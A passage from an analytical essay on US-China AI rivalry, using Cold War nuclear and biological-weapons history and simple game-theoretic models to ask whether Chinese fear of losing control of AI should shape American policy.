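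The leadership also has reasons to misrepresent its ranking. A government that would hold back even while its rival raced would do better to sound more competitive than it was, since a rival that knew the truth could race without worrying about a Chinese challenge. A government that intended to race whatever happened would gain by sounding cautious, because that might encourage Americans who wanted to slow down. So a government that would race only if its rival did and one that would race regardless could both call for AI to remain under human control, and their speeches would be hard to tell apart.

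Accounts of Politburo study sessions are better evidence of the leadership's views than remarks to foreigners, although state media publish only a summary. Triolo observes that the leadership uses these sessions to tell Chinese industry and the bureaucracy what it wants, so misleading language would risk misdirecting its own officials. Xi made his most explicit comments about losing control of AI at an international conference where he was also seeking support for a new organisation. Lu left open whether the change in tone was strategic or opportunistic.

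People who deal directly with Beijing disagree about its position on AI. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China over whether either government could contain the technology. Trump may have been describing China's reluctance to accept limits, while the official may have been describing its worry about the danger. China's leaders could give both impressions if they feared both AI and the United States.

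Choices that require China to give something up would be better evidence. The guidelines on agents create some work for developers, but they do not prevent a Chinese company from matching its American competitors. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may publish. If Beijing delayed a model as capable as Kimi K3 for safety reasons while American companies kept releasing theirs, it would be giving up part of its position to lower the risk. Outsiders would still have to rule out censorship as the real reason.

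## Earlier leaders who feared a weapon and built it anyway

Chinese leaders' private discussions of AI are not yet available to outsiders, but historians can now read some of what Soviet leaders told each other about the hydrogen bomb. They can compare what the Soviet government feared in private with what it built.

### Malenkov's warning and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, three times what its scientists had predicted. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, killing one of its crew. On 12 March Georgy Malenkov, who had succeeded Stalin as head of the Soviet government, said in a speech to voters that war with the United States "would mean the end of world civilization".

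In the same month, four senior physicists from the secret Soviet bomb programme, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, drafted an article on the danger. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the article in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). The physicists wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible and that about a hundred explosions could make life impossible worldwide. They wanted a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. The minister in charge of the programme, who had helped with the draft, sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party's first secretary, and suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who did not work on weapons.

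Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov may have known what the physicists were going to say before he gave his speech. This is a guess, because the physicists' draft alludes to an American test of 27 March and so cannot have been finished when he spoke.

The party rejected the warning. A senior leader, presumably Khrushchev or the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, vetoed the article. In April Malenkov took back his own statement, saying instead that Soviet weapons would crush any atomic attack and capitalism would collapse. The following January the Central Committee condemned his original words as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone would build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said it would be better to supply people with coffins at once. In February Khrushchev told party members that talk of the end of civilisation "cannot mobilize but demobilize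 people", according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955).

Malenkov lost his post that month, but his warning was only one of the charges. The Central Committee also blamed him for the state of Soviet farming, for favouring consumer goods over heavy industry and for his closeness to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief whom his colleagues had executed in 1953. Khrushchev wanted to remove a rival, and Smirnov and Zubok cannot tell whether he objected to the warning or merely found it useful. Khrushchev soon took a similar view, and in 1956 he had the party drop its doctrine that another world war was inevitable.

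The weapons programme continued throughout. Between August 1953 and the end of 1955 the Soviet Union carried out sixteen nuclear tests, three of them thermonuclear, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1950 to about 3,300 in 1962, and the American one from 369 to more than 27,000.

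### Why shared fear did not stop the build-up

Each side knew that the other feared nuclear war, so ignorance of that fear does not explain these numbers. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a country using the new weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". The Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told him privately that he favoured abolishing them. Holloway argues that from about this time it was "common knowledge" among American, Soviet and British leaders that nuclear war was unacceptable. In the technical sense, this means that each of them knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on.

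They kept building because they feared a war and thought that having more bombs made one less likely, or at least less one-sided. Both governments remembered the surprise attacks of 1941, and each wanted enough weapons to deter another. Accidents aside, a stored bomb added little to the danger its owner faced, while having no bombs seemed to add a great deal. Terror of nuclear war can therefore give a leader a reason to build. Smirnov and Zubok go further, concluding that understanding the danger made the confrontation worse, because fear of lagging behind "outweighed common sense".

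Khrushchev also tried to exploit the other side's fear. In 1956 he threatened Britain and France with missiles during their invasion of Egypt, and when they withdrew he believed the threat had worked, although most historians give much more weight to American financial pressure. He concluded that the side with stronger nerves would win. From 1958 he threatened Western rights in Berlin, expecting Eisenhower to back down because Eisenhower, too, knew what a war would mean. Eisenhower expected the same of Khrushchev and refused. Their shared knowledge of the danger kept both men from using the weapons, but it also encouraged Khrushchev to take risks that ended in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

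### The test ban of 1963

The superpowers did agree to stop one part of the arms race, atmospheric testing, which was harming people in peacetime. Fallout fell on everyone, including the citizens of the country doing the testing. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might claim about 10,000 victims over several thousand years. Khrushchev personally approved the publication of Sakharov's articles on fallout in 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 American government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

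On 31 March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop testing nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain agreed to join a moratorium from the end of October, and all three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October. The moratorium held for nearly three years, with no treaty and no inspections. Khrushchev ended it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his military. The two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet explosion that had no military purpose except to intimidate.

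A permanent ban on all tests failed over inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, then withdrew the offer. He suspected the inspectors would be spies, and he also had a weakness to hide. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

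In July 1963 he accepted a narrower ban, on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to let in inspectors. The negotiators finished in ten days.

The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and public anger over fallout had been growing for years. But Kennedy also hoped to isolate China and hinder its bomb programme, and the Soviet government was worried about a West German one. Both governments also gave up little by signing. As Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising them vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons. By removing the most visible part of the arms race, it also reduced public pressure for further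 limits.

### The 1972 treaty on missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut the limit to one site. The argument for limiting defences was that a country with good ones might think it could strike first and survive the enemy's weakened retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Soviet leaders had resisted this argument in the 1960s, when they considered defences harmless because they saved lives.

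Greater fear does not explain the change well. Smirnov and Zubok judge that over the next two decades politicians learned relatively little beyond what they had understood in principle in the 1950s. By 1972, though, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so an agreement no longer meant accepting inferiority. Each country could also watch the other by satellite. A nationwide defence would have needed huge radars that took years to build, so the other side would have had ample warning of a breach.

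Being able to count missiles had already calmed one scare. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this belief. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

An accompanying agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002.

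### China's bomb and its small arsenal

China built the bomb mainly out of fear of American coercion. Eisenhower made clear in March 1955 and again in August 1958 that he was willing to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan-held islands off the Chinese coast. Holloway judges that he was not bluffing. Mao Zedong's government decided to pursue a bomb soon after the first of these confrontations, and Mao told colleagues in 1956 that China needed one if it did not want to be bullied.

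American efforts to stop the programme further alarmed Beijing. Kennedy's officials discussed military action against it and hoped Moscow might join in. When an American envoy hinted at this in 1963, Khrushchev was unresponsive and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. Beijing saw the test ban as aimed at China and refused to sign.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It then kept its arsenal to at most a few hundred warheads for about half a century, while the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands at their peaks.

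Poverty and technical difficulty explain some of this restraint, especially in the early decades, but not all of it, because the arsenal stayed small through thirty years of rapid economic growth. Chinese leaders seem to have believed that a few weapons able to survive an attack would be enough to prevent coercion. Fear of nuclear war is a less likely reason. Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, and in 1957 he startled other communist leaders by saying that socialism would survive a war that killed half of humanity.

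The case is therefore weak evidence about how fear of catastrophe affects leaders. It is better evidence that a Chinese government can accept being far behind if it thinks the gap does not endanger it. Khrushchev correctly predicted the size of the arsenal but was less accurate about conduct, since Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969.

China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly since about 2020, and the US Defense Department estimated that it had more than 600 warheads by 2024. Many analysts think Beijing came to doubt that a small force would survive American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, though others think it wants greater status or more freedom to act over Taiwan. If that doubt was the main cause, China was content with a small force only while it felt safe with one.

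Mao's successors could decide how many warheads were enough because a warhead can destroy a city no matter how many the enemy has. It is uncertain whether any fixed level of AI capability would be enough, and none would be if a rival's lead compounds. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive advanced AI, China already has most of the protection it needs.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

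The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed, and within about two years it was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

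President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, before there was a treaty banning them. He gave up little by doing so, because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military value in germs. But he had no way to prove that the United States had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the old American weapons sites and found nothing in use.

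Alibek recalls what people inside the programme believed, but the leadership may have ordered it for other reasons. The Soviet military wanted these weapons, and believing that the enemy was cheating made it easier to continue the programme. Inspections would have weakened that belief, whether it was a motive or an excuse, but they would have been hard to design because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant.

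In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people in the city. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and continued the weapons programme for more than a decade. Of all these cases, the leak most resembles loss of control of AI, because the work itself endangered the country doing it, without anyone deciding to use a weapon. It is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes an accident would persuade a government to stop. However, the deaths were few enough to conceal, and Soviet leaders had no reason to think that the next leak might destroy the state.

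### How AI differs from these weapons

Nuclear catastrophe required somebody to decide to use the bomb, even if a false alarm prompted the decision. An AI system could escape control while its makers were developing or testing it. In the earlier worked example, China raised the chance of catastrophe by between 3 and 10 percentage points just by racing, whereas building one more warhead raised it by almost nothing. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is thus a poor guide to what a leadership would do if it believed that building was itself dangerous. Atmospheric testing is a closer match. The superpowers did stop it, but they could keep testing underground. Developers of superintelligence may have no similar way to continue the same work without threatening the public.

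This difference matters only to leaders who believe in it. A government confident that it can control its own AI will see AI much as Khrushchev saw the bomb, as a danger in other people's hands. Chinese policymakers who regard AI as "powerful but governable" may be close to that view.

Cold War governments could also count the weapons they were limiting, or at least the missiles and bombers that would carry them. Nobody can measure AI capability from a satellite, and a copy of a model is only a computer file. Proposals to verify limits on AI therefore focus on chips and data centres, which are physical.

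Another difference is that governments ran the earlier weapons programmes, while private companies lead AI development in both countries. Kurchatov worked for the state, and the Soviet leadership kept his warning from being published. To keep a promise to the other, either government today would have to restrain firms that expect to profit from going faster. But companies that need customers and investors find it harder to keep a programme as secret as Biopreparat.

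### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences these scholars mention most often are that AI is software rather than a physical material, that it develops much faster, that private industry leads it, and that compliance is hard to check. They add that there is no agreement about the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. In 1954 the Soviet physicists could calculate how many bombs would poison the Earth. No comparable calculation exists for loss of control, so a leader who prefers not to believe in it can easily find an expert who agrees. Most of the scholars in the review also reject the term "arms race" for the competition over AI as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy.

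Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. She finds that researchers seldom need the two technologies to be alike, because they use nuclear history for purposes other than copying its institutions. They take from it warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence and stability that help them say exactly where AI is different. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. One study in the review contrasts this with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and predicts no broad agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Another study points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and questions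 whether any country could keep a lead in AI long enough to use it for safety work, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

This history's remaining use is to widen what people are willing to consider. Between 1944 and 1951, serious officials discussed handing the world's most powerful weapon to an international authority. They failed, but a similarly ambitious proposal for AI at least has a precedent.

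The review cannot show that the comparison is a good one. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of the writers she covered had already decided that it was worth using. She also searched only for works in English, and Chinese strategists may remember the same history mainly as the story of how other powers threatened China until it had its own bomb.

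## The case that Chinese concern changes nothing for Washington

Soviet leaders feared nuclear war and built thousands of bombs anyway. An American planner who ignored that fear would not have gone far wrong about the size of the Soviet arsenal. The case for treating China's fear of AI in the same way runs as follows:

1. The United States has to respond to what China does. A Chinese system that could shut down American power stations would be equally dangerous whether or not its builders were afraid of it.
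2. A frightened racer and an indifferent one build the same systems. Both buy all the chips they can and train the largest models they can.
3. Washington cannot tell them apart.
4. Mistaken restraint could be irreversible.
5. Therefore the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

A defender of this argument can accept that Xi sincerely fears AI catastrophe, and even that he would prefer a world without superintelligence, because neither would reduce China's computing power. The defender can add that stopping while China raced on would be a worse mistake for the United States than racing against a China that was willing to stop. If it stopped, it might never catch up, whereas racing unnecessarily would waste money and run a risk that it might well survive.

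### Who makes the argument

Donald Trump came close to making this case in November 2026, when the journalist Ross Douthat interviewed him for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Douthat pointed out that AI industry leaders themselves speak of a 10% chance that the technology will destroy humanity. Trump answered, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that he also said the danger was less real than people claimed and could be managed. He did not mind guardrails, but he rejected any that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Eleven days later he told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet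 Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Trump combines this argument with two others. He told Douthat that China has no guardrails, which is the indifference argument. In September he had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, which would make anyone's fear of it irrelevant. He also said that month that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, Trump downplays* (2026).

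Others who hold this view concede that the danger is real. Sexton (2025) wrote in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that building superintelligence was risky but that "Letting China build it first is even riskier."

*Promethean Rivalry*, published in April 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the argument at greater length. It covers catastrophic risks from AI, including loss of control of AI agents, and concludes that "simply outcompeting China" might work better than limited agreements on safety. CNAS considers China's poor safety culture the greatest source of risk and expects little from Chinese diplomats. It also says that American talk of extinction puts off developing countries, which suspect that safety rules would hold them back, and that Beijing encourages this suspicion.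 CNAS therefore recommends that the United States pursue "decisive technical superiority". Still, it rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, the best of the four areas it studied, and wants American diplomacy on AI safety to continue more discreetly.

Two articles from the American Enterprise Institute give good reasons for the United States not to halt AI development unilaterally, but neither shows that it should refuse limits it could verify. In the first, an October 2025 article that Roussel and colleagues quote, James Pethokoukis wrote that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The second criticises people who want a unilateral halt and points out that the Soviet Union ignored the treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet example is also a reason to distrust a treaty without inspections.

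Some people who support developing AI quickly give reasons that have nothing to do with Chinese motives. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, replied that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, according to ITIF (2026). Chinese concern also doesn't address the argument for racing that is based on who would govern with advanced AI. CNAS, for example, warns about surrendering humanity's technological future to an authoritarian regime.

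### How the two racers respond to American speed

The second premise is true as long as the United States keeps its present pace, but the argument is about what pace it should choose. Suppose China's pace follows a simple rule:

China's pace = b + r × America's pace

Here b is the pace China would choose for its own reasons, such as economic growth, and r is how much China's pace rises for each one-point rise in America's. This example uses invented numbers. America's present pace is 100, an indifferent racer has b = 80 and r = 0, and a conditional racer has b = 20 and r = 0.6.

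| America's pace | Indifferent China's pace | America's margin | Conditional China's pace | America's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 92 | 28 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 | 80 | −30 | 50 | 0 |

In the middle row, an indifferent China and a conditional China look identical. If the United States speeds up by 20 points, its margin over an indifferent China grows by 20 points. Its margin over a conditional China grows by only 8, because that China speeds up by 12, which also adds to the danger both countries share. If the United States halves its pace, an indifferent China overtakes it, while a conditional China slows to the same speed.

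The bottom row is only partly good news for supporters of restraint. The United States loses its margin even against a conditional racer, because some of China's speed has nothing to do with America. To keep its margin, it would need an agreement that made China slow more than it would on its own.

China can respond only to the pace it believes the United States is keeping. If the United States cuts its pace from 100 to 50 but Chinese planners believe only half of the cut, they estimate the American pace at 75 and choose 65 for their own. The United States then falls behind China, which would have matched its pace had it believed the full cut.

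The first premise, that the United States must respond to China, strengthens this objection. Suppose America's pace is 40 + 0.75 × China's pace. With a conditional China, the United States settles at 100 and China at 80, as in the middle row. Now suppose Washington decides to go 10 points faster at every level of Chinese pace. If China is indifferent, America's pace rises to 110 and stays there. If China is conditional, each side keeps responding to the other until the United States reaches about 118 and China about 91. If Washington instead goes 10 points slower at every level, the United States and a conditional China settle at about 82 and 69. American policy would therefore partly determine the Chinese pace that Washington then had to respond to.

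Nobody knows how large r is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contains one piece of evidence that it is above zero, a single remark at a conference. The analyst Samm Sacks was at the Shanghai AI conference in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Since economic growth seems to explain more of China's behaviour than fear does, b is probably large and r modest for AI as a whole. The irrelevance argument may be nearly right about factory software and chatbots, but r could be much higher for superintelligence, which China does not need in order to make its factories richer.

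The United States can also try to slow China directly. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, the export rule of November 2026 would require an American licence for advanced chips going to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is meant to keep China from using American-designed processors in other countries. Such controls limit what China can do, whatever its motives, but if China is a conditional racer, they may also make it try harder.

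### Responding to what China is doing now

Even if the United States must respond to China's actions, those actions do not clearly call for developing AI at full speed. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American chip restrictions may explain part of that gap, so it does not prove that Chinese ambition is low.

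Americans have responded to a Chinese project that may not have existed. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of federal dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

The second premise also leaves out how carefully each China would build. Of two equally capable systems, the one whose developer has spent a year learning to control it is less dangerous. A government that feared loss of control would have more reason to spend that year on control. CNAS cannot consistently treat China's safety culture as the greatest source of risk and also hold that Beijing's attitude to safety is irrelevant.

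### Testing China with an offer

The third premise is largely right about speeches, which a frightened government and an indifferent one could both give. But Washington could learn something from how China responds to an American slowdown. If the United States verifiably cut its pace from 100 to 90, the conditional racer in the example would slow from 80 to 74. A 6-point drop might be hard to notice, and a chip shortage could also cause it.

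An offer of mutual inspections would be more informative. In June 2025 Mark Beall told a House of Representatives hearing that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Beall (2025) wanted the United States to compete hard with China commercially and militarily while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, and thought a deal might be possible if the two countries could work out adequate verification. An indifferent racer would have little reason to accept inspectors in its data centres just to slow itself down. If Beijing refused a fair offer, the argument that Chinese concern is irrelevant would gain support. But China might also refuse because it feared spies more than AI, as Khrushchev may have feared what inspectors would find in the Soviet Union.

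### Two mistakes that might be irreversible

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall, dispute the fourth premise by questioning whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Roussel and colleagues consider this challenge important. If the losers would survive and recover, restraint would be a serious mistake but not a permanent one.

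This objection only partly succeeds, because someone who thinks permanent domination is merely possible may still be unwilling to risk it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes AI safety research less likely to succeed. Losing control of a superintelligence could be at least as permanent as losing a race to China. The premise is therefore a reason to avoid both outcomes, and is not enough on its own to decide whether to race.

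They also argue that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits people expect from racing, with much less risk. This would work only if China were willing to cooperate or the United States could deter it. Chinese concern would make cooperation easier, though deterrence might work without that concern.

The weight each mistake deserves depends partly on how dangerous haste is. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Few governments that believed him would run that risk to avoid second place, though one that put the chance at 1% might.

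Christiano also gives a reason to doubt that the fastest developer would keep its lead. If American laboratories race without better security, he expects China to steal the finished models, which would quickly erase a lead that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But poor security also makes pausing harder, because a system held back for safety reasons could leak. He wants developers to stop improving the most advanced systems until security and control have caught up. Trump's wish to avoid "a deep second position" therefore doesn't automatically justify maximum speed, because securing a model takes engineers away from building the next one.

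### Three American policies and three Chinas

Washington has more choices than racing and stopping. Three policies are worth comparing:

- Full speed: the United States develops AI as fast as it can and offers no limits.
- A lead with an offer: it stays ahead, and offers to limit the most dangerous work if China accepts the same limits and both can check.
- Slowing alone: it cuts its pace without waiting for China.

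Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, supports something like the middle policy. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead. He also thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without talking to each other about the risks.

The table pairs these policies with three types of government. One races and is indifferent to catastrophe. The other two fear catastrophe and want to avoid loss of control, but the security seeker would accept equality, while the dominance seeker wants to be ahead.

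| | Indifferent racer | Frightened security seeker | Frightened dominance seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Best, by a little. The US gets its largest lead, at some cost in safety. | Worst. Both race and run a risk that both wanted to avoid. | China races too, and may cut corners to catch up. |
| A lead with an offer | China refuses. The US keeps a lead but loses some time. | Best. China accepts if it can see that the US is keeping the limits. | Best, if inspections work. China may accept limits while it expects to lose, and will cheat if it can. |
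| Slowing alone | Worst. China takes the lead. | China may follow if it can see the slowdown, but the US cannot be sure that it has. | Worst. China takes the lead despite its fear. |

The irrelevance argument is sound in the first column unless full speed is so dangerous that the United States would do better to hold back even while an indifferent China raced. A sufficiently frightened China would likewise hold back alone.

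The third column is the hardest to judge. A dominance seeker would not slow down if it saw the United States do so, and in that respect it resembles an indifferent racer. But it still dislikes catastrophe, and if it expected to lose the race, it might prefer an agreed limit to losing a race that also risked catastrophe. The United States would have to remain able to resume quickly, because China would keep the agreement only while it thought it could not win by cheating.

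When Washington does not know which kind of Chinese government it faces, a lead with an offer is the least bad policy. It is best in two columns and a close second in the other, where the gap depends on what the United States would lose by making the offer. Suppose, with invented values, that the United States loses 1 if China refuses, because of lost time, and gains 9 if China accepts. The offer is then worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 10%. If inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so that the United States loses 4 from a failed offer and gains 6 from a successful one, the chance has to be above 40%. Evidence that Chinese leaders fear loss of control raises that chance, so it can change what Washington should do even if it never establishes which kind of government China has.

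### Feigned fear

Defenders of full-speed AI development can reply that if fear of AI wins concessions, Beijing will pretend to be afraid. In September 2026 Trump suggested that critics of AI were helping opponents who might include China. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* says that China appears to be stirring up opposition to American data centres. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, makes a similar accusation in Transformer's article. Meta, which wants to build data centres, funds his group.

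Even if the accusation is true, it reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe. They would welcome an American slowdown even if they thought AI was harmless, and more so if they were terrified of American superintelligence.

Feigned fear would help Beijing most if the United States were willing to slow down alone. It would help much less if Washington offered only limits that took effect once inspections began. China could still gain by dragging out the talks if Washington held back in the meantime, or by using its inspectors as spies. Washington could counter the stalling by continuing at its normal pace until the inspectors arrived. That would mean more racing, and if Christiano is right that superintelligence could be a year away, there might not be time for long talks.

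### Whether a lead buys bargaining power

Another reply is that American speed may make China willing to negotiate. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay, described in Transformer. He proposed that a coalition of democracies expand its AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior AI-equipped military. By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of AI models and coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*).

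An American lead might well persuade a Chinese government that seeks dominance to negotiate, because a government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits. But if it seeks security, a lead can produce an agreement only if the terms frighten it less than continuing to race. Amodei's original offer would have required the Communist Party to give up its rule, which is close to what a frightened Chinese leadership would be racing to prevent.

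Nuclear history gives the claim little support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when it had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and better satellites also helped make the 1972 agreement possible.

The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. With the values used earlier, a trailing side facing a capability gap of 0.2 will match a pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.57 times as bad as winning would be good. If the gap doubles to 0.4, that threshold rises to about 2.10. The leading side becomes more willing to stop as the gap grows, and at 0.4 it would pause even if the other side raced. On these assumptions, an American lead makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

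CNAS draws the opposite lesson about equality, arguing that if China were nearly as capable as the United States, the two would lower their standards to compete. In the model, equals do this when both fear catastrophe too little, but they can sustain a mutual pause when they fear it more. Whether CNAS is right therefore depends on how much each government fears a catastrophe, so Washington has to consider Chinese concern when deciding how large a lead it wants.

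### American promises after the next election

The most awkward objection for supporters of an offer is that the United States might not keep its own limits. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defended the decision by saying that Biden had restrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". A Chinese official who watched this would doubt any American limit that rested on a president's signature.

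Elections could also push policy the other way. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), and Trump said in the same interview that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out the four-year presidential cycle, which may lead a ruling party to put winning the next election ahead of the country's long-term interests. Chinese planners would have to estimate how fast the United States will be moving several years from now, under a president who has not yet been elected.

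In the response function, this doubt raises the pace China expects from America. If Beijing thinks any American slowdown will end in 2029, a conditional racer may behave almost exactly like an indifferent one. The irrelevance argument would then be correct in practice, though Washington would be the cause.

An agreement need not depend entirely on trust in future presidents. China would keep its laboratories and chips, so if inspectors reported that the United States had resumed work, China could do the same. It would lose the time between the American breach and its own restart. That delay would be tolerable if a breach took years to matter, but dangerous if it took weeks. A treaty would also be harder to undo than an executive order. The 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, through six changes of president, before the United States withdrew.

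### A strategy that does not depend on China's motives

Washington could also take precautions that make sense whatever Beijing wants. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States, especially if it is driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, much as the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to keep US options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

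Resilience is useful whichever of the three Chinas Washington faces. A dominance seeker or an indifferent racer would gain less by getting ahead if the United States could withstand what it built. Washington could more safely wait for an agreement with a security seeker, because misjudging China's intentions would be less likely to ruin the United States. Resilience therefore weakens the fourth premise without requiring Washington to know what Xi thinks.

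Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could still alarm China, since some means of countering AI-enabled weapons might also be useful for attack. Chinese planners would be more likely to accept hardened American power grids than American tools for disabling Chinese military systems. And because the strategy would not change the pace of AI development, it offers more protection against a hostile China than against an American system its own makers could not control.

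## What two fearful states would need in order to hold back

An offer of mutual limits is useful only if each government thinks the other will probably keep them. How sure each must be depends on how much it would lose by keeping the limits while the other cheated, and by racing when the other meant to stop.

### How much trust restraint requires

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on this comparison. A trustworthy state, in his sense, would rather return another state's restraint than exploit it, which makes it a conditional racer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state gives a value of 4 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing while the other side holds back, 2 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back pays when

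4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

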